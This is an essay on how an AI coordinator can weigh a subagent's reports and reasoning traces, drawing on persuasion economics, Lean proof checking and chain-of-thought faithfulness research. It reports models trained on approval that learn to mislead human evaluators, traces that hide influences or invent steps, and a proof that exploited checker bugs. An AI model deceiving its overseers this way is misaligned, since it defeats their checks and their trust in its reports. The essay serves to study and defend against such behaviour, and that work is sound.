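A receiver should also revise its opinion of the source based on what it finds in the content. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed people claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and attributed them to a clinical nurse specialist or to a drug addict. People gave less weight to claims from sources they thought unreliable, and they thought less of sources that made unexpected claims.

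By checking a few steps, a coordinator can judge how far to trust the rest. Suppose a careful subagent gets 1% of its steps wrong and a careless one 20%. If the coordinator checks four steps and finds no errors, that result is about 2.3 times as likely with the careful subagent. If it checks one step and finds an error, that result is 20 times as likely with the careless one. The coordinator can infer carelessness more safely from a step it has established is wrong than from one it merely finds surprising, since a subagent that has discovered something new will also surprise its readers.

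### Who gets a hearing

The psychologist Hugo Mercier has argued that arguments allow people to communicate when they don't trust each other enough to accept bare statements. Dutilh Novaes replies that trust comes in even earlier, because people must notice a speaker and choose that speaker over others competing for their time before they engage with what the speaker says. Someone who suspects a trick has reason to expect defective arguments, and may reasonably decline to judge them because judging arguments is difficult.

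Dutilh Novaes's main example is vaccination. Scientific arguments have done little to persuade hesitant parents who distrust the pharmaceutical industry, while recommendations from their own doctors work better. This fits the account, but it would also happen if parents read the arguments and rejected premises that came from sources they distrust.

The arithmetic of checking supports part of Dutilh Novaes's case. Suppose the coordinator is the reader with *d* = 90% and *f* = 0, and a wrong fix again does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If a subagent is right 60% of the time, the coordinator would apply none of its fixes without checking. If it checks 100 reports, it applies 60 right fixes and 4 wrong ones, for a net gain worth 44 right fixes. If the subagent is right 95% of the time, checking 100 reports adds a gain worth only 18 right fixes, because most of the fixes were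 safe to apply anyway. If the subagent is right 20% of the time, checking is worth nothing, because a pass raises the odds that a fix is right to only 2.5:1, and the coordinator still would not apply it. Checking is useless to this coordinator when the sender is right less than about 29% of the time.

A better checker lowers that threshold. If the reader caught 99% of flawed arguments, even a sender that was right only 4% of the time would be worth checking. Dutilh Novaes's argument is therefore strongest for busy people judging difficult arguments, and much weaker where checking is accurate and takes little effort.

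### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics now has proof checkers so good that it hardly matters who wrote a proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, a proof counts only if a small program called the kernel accepts it.

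On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified a day later that the proof was correct, which didn't require anyone to read all 17 million lines.

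The certification followed four tests from a blog post published the week before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- **The formal statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
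- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. They ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Readers needed to place little trust even in the person running the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a series of checks run with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. A human referee with that connection would have a conflict of interest, but anyone could run the same programs and compare the results, and one of the independent checkers got through the full proof in under half an hour.

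Proof checkers can contain errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The developers released a correction an hour after receiving a minimal example, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to a release note from Lean (2026), an independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a sender looking for bugs in all of them.

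*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a response to this problem, a checker that comes with a proof that it will never accept a false theorem. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

No checker can decide whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous for a receiver, because the proof will then pass.

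A valid proof can also prove a different claim from the one a reader assumes it proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw checked code alongside a paper could easily have assumed so. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

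Checking the statement can be a large job too. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was easier because its statement was already in Mathlib. Even so, most people can't read Lean, so they accept the result on the word of those who can. Formal checking has reduced what they must trust from 17 million lines to a short statement and its definitions, the checkers, and the honesty of many people, who would all have to be wrong at once.

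### Reasoning written for a weaker checker

Most arguments outside mathematics have no formal checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school mathematics problems to try to train models to write reasoning that a weaker reader could check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions the verifier would accept, correct ones in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so that each verifier trained on earlier attempts to fool it.

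In terms of the arithmetic above, the helpful prover learned to lower *f*, and the sneaky prover supplied flawed arguments that the verifier could use to raise its *d*. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training gave them no protection against a prover that was trying to mislead them. Training for correct answers alone produced somewhat more accurate solutions but tended to make them harder to follow.

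Since then, the ability to check reasoning has improved most where a formal checker exists. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. However, raw reasoning traces have become harder to monitor in the newest models.

### Checking the time-zone report

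The coordinator can check the parts of the subagent's report on which the decision depends, starting with the quoted log entry, even though it can't turn the report into a formal proof. If the coordinator finds the entry in the log, the odds are 6:1 however often the subagent invents entries, and it should apply the fix. If the entry isn't there, the coordinator shouldn't apply the fix, and it has good reason to doubt the other eleven steps.

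It should then look for what the report leaves out, starting with the order times, because a single misdated order from noon would count heavily against the diagnosis. The subagent may have missed such an order rather than hidden it, because it stopped looking once it had an explanation that fitted.

If the coordinator can reproduce the fault, a test can replace most of the argument. The coordinator creates an order at half past eleven at night, sees the wrong date, applies the fix to a copy of the program and tries again. If the date is now right, the fix cures that fault, no matter who proposed it or how bad the twelve steps were. But the complaint may be about a different fault. The misdated orders may have come through an import tool that never runs the corrected line. The coordinator should therefore base the test on the original complaint and not simply run one that the subagent supplies,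 just as the Lean volunteers stated the Riemann hypothesis in a file of their own.

If the fault can't be reproduced, the coordinator has to rely on reading the reasoning. The subagent has been right about only 8 of 20 such bugs, so the odds start at 0.67:1 and a pass needs a likelihood ratio of 6. Even if the coordinator never rejects a sound argument, it would have to catch at least five of every six flawed ones. It can test whether it does on old reports with known outcomes, as long as it judges the reasoning before looking at the outcome.

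## Treating displayed reasoning as rhetoric: discount what was chosen to persuade

A coordinator that finds the quoted entry in the log knows that the entry exists, but not why the subagent quoted it. The subagent may have looked for one thing and found it, or looked for many things and mentioned the only one that supported its conclusion. The entry looks the same in both cases, but it should raise the coordinator's confidence much less in the second.

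People who treat displayed reasoning as rhetoric ask how the text came to be shown. They discount it to the extent that the same process would have produced equally good text for a wrong answer. They don't have to assume that the sender lies.

### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but may leave things out. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, so a blue stamp is evidence of a diamond. But if there are enough kinds of sign to choose from, and the buyer takes each one at face value, the arguer can make the buyer believe anything.

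The essay's simplest example is a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What a listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

| Speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio for "favours heads" | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
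| Chose those three flips before seeing the results | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Names every head and never mentions tails | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, so the same true sentence is strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky advises treating the observation as "a speaker with this rule said the fourth flip was heads", not as seeing the fourth flip oneself.

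### Senders with an interest in the outcome

Economists have studied this problem by assuming that the receiver knows the sender's motives and responds rationally. In these models, how much the receiver can learn depends on what the sender is free to do.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes a sender who can, without penalty, say anything to a receiver who can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. In the paper's best-known example, the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender would prefer a somewhat higher action. If the sender's preferred action is 0.1 too high, it can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3, because finer distinctions would give it a reason to exaggerate. If its preferred action is more than 0.25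 too high, it can't credibly convey anything. A subagent whose training rewarded it whenever a coordinator applied its fix would be in a similar position, and if certain wording got fixes applied, it would use that wording for every diagnosis.

Senders can do better if they have facts that the receiver can check. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. Suppose every product has a test score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and salesmen show only scores above 50. Buyers who see no score will then expect about 25, so a salesman whose product scored 49 does better to show it. Once salesmen with scores in the forties show theirs, the same applies to those in the thirties, and so on down. In Milgrom's model, the salesman discloses everything because the buyer treats anything withheld as bad news.

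This works only if the buyer knows that the salesman has the information. If some products were never tested, a missing score may not mean a bad one. Likewise, if the coordinator knows that the subagent had the order times missing from the time-zone report, their absence should count heavily against the diagnosis, but it should count for less if the subagent may never have looked for them.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. In a comment on the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky suggests that a listener's confidence should rise as the clever arguer keeps making points, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more.

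### The prosecutor who hides nothing

A sender can also influence the receiver by choosing which evidence to create. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and so convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of the investigation, but lets the prosecutor decide which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

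Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3 in 7 innocent defendants. It then points to guilt in 60 cases: all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, the probability of guilt is

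$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

That is just enough to convict, because in the model an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge is still right in 70 cases: 30 of the 60 convictions and all 40 acquittals.

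A subagent that chose its own tests could do this to the coordinator. Suppose 60 out of 100 diagnoses are right, and the subagent picks a test that all 60 right fixes pass, along with 15 of the 40 wrong ones. The odds that a passing fix is right are then exactly 4:1, the coordinator's threshold. If the coordinator applies all 75 passing fixes, the harm from the 15 wrong ones cancels the good from the 60 right ones, so it does no better than if it had applied none.

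The coordinator's obvious defence is to choose the test itself. It could also commit to a stricter standard. If the subagent knew that the coordinator would reject anything below 9:1, its best test would let through only about 7 wrong fixes, and the coordinator would gain the equivalent of about 33 right ones. But the coordinator would then have to reject a fix that reached 5:1, even if it looked worth applying.

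### The best of fifty

A program can generate fifty versions of a model's rationale and send the best one within minutes, whereas a person will rarely do this with a memo.

Suppose one attempt yields a convincing rationale for a right answer with probability 0.30 and for a wrong answer with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio of a convincing rationale is then 6. If the sender makes *n* independent attempts and shows a convincing one whenever it has one, the ratio becomes

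$$\frac{1-0.70^n}{1-0.95^n}$$

| Attempts | Convincing rationale for a right answer | Convincing rationale for a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the diagnosis, from 1.5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 9:1 |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 3.7 | 5.5:1 |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 | 3.6:1 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 | 2.3:1 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 1.6:1 |

The rationale in the last row may be word for word the same as the one in the first, but with nine or more attempts, it no longer justifies applying the fix.

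Making fifty attempts doesn't destroy the information. Showing only the best one does. A coordinator that saw all fifty would expect about 15 convincing rationales for a right answer and two or three for a wrong one, which is usually easy to tell apart. Even a single rationale picked at random from the fifty would keep its ratio of 6. And if the sender found nothing convincing in fifty attempts, the answer would almost certainly be wrong. (Attempts by the same model probably resemble each other, so in practice the ratio would fall more slowly than in the table.)

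Receivers often don't know whether anyone selected what they see. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a firm that must decide how much to invest after receiving a central bank's report, without knowing whether it is the official report or a message chosen by the country's leader. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the subagent made one attempt and a 10% chance that it showed the best of fifty. The ratio falls from 6 to about 2.7, barely enough to reach 4:1. A small chance of selection lowers the ratio this much because selected rationales are nearly always convincing, so they make up a large share of the convincing ones.

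### Refusing to be argued with

A receiver that can't tell good arguments from bad ones may do best to ignore them. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history to fit a theory about the planet Venus. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander went on to read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted each other. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that finding an argument convincing meant little in this field, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

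Alexander notes that this is the correct Bayesian response if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. He still trusts his own judgement in most cases, and gives it up mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields.

The coordinator could test itself the way Alexander did by accident. It could ask the subagent to argue, in twelve equally confident steps, that a caching fault caused the wrong dates, and in twelve more that the import tool did. If it finds all three reports convincing, it has learned that its sense of conviction is nearly worthless as evidence about this kind of bug.

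In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. This would explain why people readily find reasons for opinions they already hold and rarely look hard for objections.

The theory gives less support for ignoring arguments, because it implies that people judge other people's reasons better than their own. Few people working alone solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, but most groups that discuss it do. In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. Alexander's experience is consistent with this, because judging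 arguments about ancient history takes specialist knowledge, which the puzzle doesn't require. A language model has no such evolutionary history, so whether it reasons to persuade depends on what its training rewarded.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People with the passage in front of them had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, models wrote programs, and student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked.

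The researchers used two reward signals for the questions. One imitated people's judgements on this task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' responses. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to check them with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training | People's overall error rate, before | After |
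|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more likely to be right. With the task-specific reward, people choosing between two answers picked the right one less than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the questions and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they were not being careless.

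Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, the question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence, pick fragments of the passage that supported its answer, and contradict itself less. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being right instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

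The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date, and the time limits were short. But Palod and colleagues also found persuasion without accuracy in explanations from the much larger DeepSeek V3. The way developers train models to reason has changed, though. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the now common method, in which a program checks the final answer and training typically puts no direct pressure on the trace. This method selects traces for leading to right answers, whether or not they would convince anyone.

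### Text that need not mean what it says

Kambhampati and colleagues don't take this as a reason to trust traces. They call the text before the answer "intermediate tokens" because they think "reasoning" and "thinking" assume too much. A language model computes each token afresh from the text so far, so when DeepSeek R1 writes "aha", they think the only certain change is that the text now contains that word, even though readers imagine a sudden insight. In the researchers' view, intermediate tokens help the model reach an answer but needn't help a reader understand it, so making them look more human would create false confidence. They think trust should come from checking the answer.

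*State over Tokens* (2025) gives a related account, in which the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next. Their role in that computation may differ from what the words mean in English.

The main experimental support comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), by a team that largely overlaps with Kambhampati's. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of A* (a standard search algorithm) and a correct route. The trace listed the squares A* considered and their estimated costs. Unlike English prose, such a trace is either valid or invalid, and a program can check it line by line.

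The researchers then made a second training set by swapping the traces between mazes. Every example still had the correct route, but its trace now described a search of some other maze. If traces help models by teaching them the procedure the traces describe, models trained on this set should have performed very badly. The table shows how often models found a legal route on four types of maze. The models had trained only on the first type.

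| Training data | Wilson mazes (same type as training) | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and routes | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces and routes | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace with a correct route, yet they did about as well as models trained on correct traces. In a second pair of models, trained on a different type of maze, the one trained on swapped traces scored 95.4% on the cave-like mazes, against 62.1% for the other. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, so Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning.

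Further training that rewarded correct routes did not reliably make traces more valid. On one type of maze, it raised the share of correct routes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those routes that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. On grids with no walls, a model trained on mazes solved only 5 out of 100 and often filled its entire context window with search steps.

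These results show that a trace can improve answers without being true of the problem. They don't show that the traces of large commercial models are like this, because those models learned from human writing, in which the reasons usually bear on the conclusions. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model that had learned from ordinary text, but they still had to supply the mismatched traces. They hold that intermediate tokens may have a meaning that people can interpret, but don't have to.

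### What full discounting gives up

Ignoring all displayed reasoning keeps a receiver from being talked into mistakes, but also from being talked out of them. Alexander concedes that although people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Experiments have measured a similar drawback in AI agents that resist their peers' reasoning.

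Suppose the coordinator knows that the subagent makes one attempt at a rationale, so a right diagnosis is 6 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a convincing rationale. Over 100 reports, it would see convincing rationales for 18 of the 60 right diagnoses and 2 of the 40 wrong ones. Applying those 20 fixes would produce a net gain equivalent to 10 right fixes. If the coordinator discounted every rationale completely, it would apply none of the fixes and lose that gain.

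Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side has no reason to imagine that more is hidden, so they should still count the other side's evidence. Filtering is most dangerous to someone who hears an argument for the first time and from only one side. An opposing advocate might then supply what the first one left out.

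A claim that the receiver can check keeps its value whatever the sender's motive, as the maze experiments illustrate. The researchers' program accepts a trace only if its steps reach the goal and produce the same route that the model gave as its answer. A trace that passes therefore proves that the route is legal, whatever happened inside the model. An invalid trace is informative for some models. When the model trained on correct traces solved Wilson mazes, only 2.3% of its correct routes came with invalid traces, but all its wrong routes did, so an invalid trace had a likelihood ratio of about 0.02 for a correct route over a wrong one. When a similar model faced longer searches than it had trained on, nearly half its correct routes had invalid traces, and the ratio rose to about 0.5. For the models trained on swapped traces, the ratio was 1. A receiver with a good checker can still learn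 a lot from a trace's validity, even though Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a correct answer doesn't require a valid trace.

The case for discounting is also weaker for raw traces than for reports. *The Bottom Line*, the essay that introduced the clever arguer, contrasts that figure with a curious inquirer who examines all the signs on the boxes before writing down a probability. The inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in the boxes rather than, like the arguer's, on which owner paid more. A trace that comes before the answer might be more like the inquirer's notes. But a trace can also be a justification for an answer the model has already settled on, and developers sometimes shape traces for readers, which need not make them better evidence. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that an early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that its answers got worse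 after DeepSeek retrained it on readable English examples.

### How many entries did the subagent look for?

The coordinator should give no weight to the fluency and confidence of the twelve steps. The quoted log entry deserves some weight if it is real, but how much depends on how the subagent found it.

So far the entry has had a likelihood ratio of 4, because the subagent would find one like it for 60% of right diagnoses and 15% of wrong ones. Suppose five kinds of entry could support a diagnosis of a time-zone error, each with these percentages, and finding one kind doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The report quotes one real entry.

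| What the subagent did | Likelihood ratio of the report | Odds, from 1.5:1 | Apply the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for one kind of entry and found it | 4 | 6:1 | Yes |
| Looked for the five kinds in random order and stopped at the first it found | 1.8 | 2.7:1 | No |
| Looked for all five kinds and quoted everything it found | 0.2 | 0.3:1 | No |

In the last row, four searches found nothing, and each failure counts against the diagnosis. The coordinator would reach the same conclusion if the report omitted the failures, as long as the coordinator knew that the subagent had looked for all five.

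The coordinator can often tell which row applies by reading the subagent's stored transcript. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls and their results from their scepticism, because these must have a meaning outside the model. The subagent ran its searches to find the fault, and a list of them is much harder to slant than a report. Without the transcript, the coordinator can decide for itself which entry should exist if the diagnosis is right, and look for it.

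## Treating displayed reasoning as a by-product of computation: read it for what it reveals

The searches in the stored transcript show what the subagent looked for, but not when it settled on a time-zone error. If the subagent runs on a model with downloadable weights, the transcript can also include its raw reasoning trace. Suppose the subagent names a time-zone error in the second sentence of that trace, before it has opened the log. This contradicts none of the twelve steps in the report, but it suggests that the subagent went looking for an entry to support a guess, which makes the entry weaker evidence.

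A coordinator that reads the trace this way treats it as something the subagent produced while working, and asks what it shows about the work. The coordinator doesn't have to trust the subagent or accept its argument.

### The trace as a scratchpad

The case for reading traces rests on how language models compute. A model runs once through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many consecutive steps it can take before it has to write something. For a longer calculation, it writes an intermediate result and uses it in later runs. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that all of this extra step-by-step computation has to pass through the text of the trace. Models that write a row of dots instead of a trace don't benefit by default, because the dots carry no information from one step to the next. The text is also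 usually in a language people can read, whereas most methods for studying a network's internals produce lists of features that are hard to interpret and only approximate what the network does.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) proposes thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad the model uses than as an account of its reasoning. A scratchpad need not record everything, but it should be most informative about work the model could not do without it.

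A Google DeepMind team led by Scott Emmons drew a related distinction in 2025, which Li and colleagues describe as chain of thought as rationalisation versus chain of thought as computation. In rationalisation, the model could have answered without the trace, and the same earlier process produces both the trace and the answer. In computation, the answer depends on intermediate results that the model wrote down. Asked which language most Parisians speak, a model will say French with or without written reasoning. To follow a faulty date through eight functions in a program, it will probably need to write down what each function does to the date.

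Researchers can test which kind of trace they have. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer had stopped changing, the model had probably settled on its conclusion before the rest of the trace. They also corrupted traces to see whether the answer changed accordingly. Larger models did worse on such tests, and nostalgebraist thinks this is more likely because they find more questions easy than because they hide more. The researchers had found some support for that explanation. If an experimenter inserts an argument that Parisians speak Italian, a model that knows better will still answer French. The test counts that as unfaithful, although the model could pass only by giving an answer it had good reason to reject.

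A receiver can't tell from the type of model alone whether a trace helped produce the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, studied commonsense and analytical problems, on which written reasoning often helps little. Models trained on the traces of other reasoning models relied heavily on their own traces. Instruction-tuned models and reasoning models not trained this way often reached their answers before writing a trace. The study also found that a trace can steer an answer without faithfully describing the reasons for it.

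Even a trace that the model needs may be unreadable. METR concedes that if written reasoning helps a model solve a problem, the text must contain some information about the problem, but a reader may not be able to understand it. The maze models in the previous section did well with traces that described the wrong maze, and Kambhampati and colleagues hold that such tokens needn't mean anything to people. Models also need traces for fewer and fewer tasks, as GPT-6 Astra showed.

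### Influences that traces leave out

The main evidence against taking traces at face value comes from experiments with hints. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If the answer changes to (A), the hint presumably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

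Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They worded prompts to bias a model towards particular answers, and the model's explanations did not reveal the bias. Those models did not have the long reasoning traces of later ones, so Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models in 2025. They found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in only 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), a replication, put R1's rate at 74.8%. It attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

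Both rates make silence weak evidence that nothing swayed the model. Suppose the person who reported the wrong dates added, "Probably a time-zone thing," and the subagent's trace never mentions it. Suppose also that the remark had an even chance of swaying the subagent, and that a subagent it hadn't swayed would never mention it. If swayed subagents mention such remarks 39% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 and lowers the probability of influence from 50% to 38%. At 74.8%, the ratio is 0.25 and the probability falls to 20%. If subagents sometimes mention remarks that didn't sway them, silence is even weaker evidence.

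In the hint test, a model's answer can also change for reasons other than the hint. Anthropic's version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used questions that the model had first answered wrongly, with a hint that gave the right answer. METR put 198 such questions to the model twice without any hint. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time, so some of the answers counted as unacknowledged hint use may have been lucky guesses or successful second attempts.

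Nobody had to plant a hint in the experiments of Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", to which the right answers must differ. Fifteen commercial and open models, plus one that had received no training as an assistant, answered each question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

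- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards Yes or towards No across the whole group of similar questions;
- the model did worse on the question whose right answer went against that leaning.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200. In one of those wrong answers, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. A reader who saw only one of these traces could take it for an honest attempt.

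The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions. They acknowledge that different wording may lead a model to recall different facts. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, models cited the same facts and argued from them differently. The researchers could also partly predict a model's leaning from its internal activations before it began to reason.

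Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when it had the smaller budget, but with the larger one it sometimes went on to invent reasons for a Yes or a No.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*, although it had done no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model called the step obviously invalid. Models trained to reason at length took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary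 models from the same developer.

The researchers conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones. An illogical step shows that the displayed argument fails, but a trace without one may still omit what decided the answer. However, a bad step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The researchers had kept only correct solutions to the Putnam problems, so rejecting any of those answers because of a bad step would have been a mistake.

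### When an omission counts as unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test fails to distinguish leaving something out from misrepresenting it. A network does many things in parallel, so any account of them in ordinary sentences has to be selective. Such an account may fail to mention the professor and still describe reasoning that contributed to the answer.

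They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. For every model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the traces behind changed answers never acknowledged the hint. Among other tests on those traces, they replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. They also trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether it now answered differently. In this second test, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could examine contained a step that affected the answer. Gemma's rates were consistently lower.

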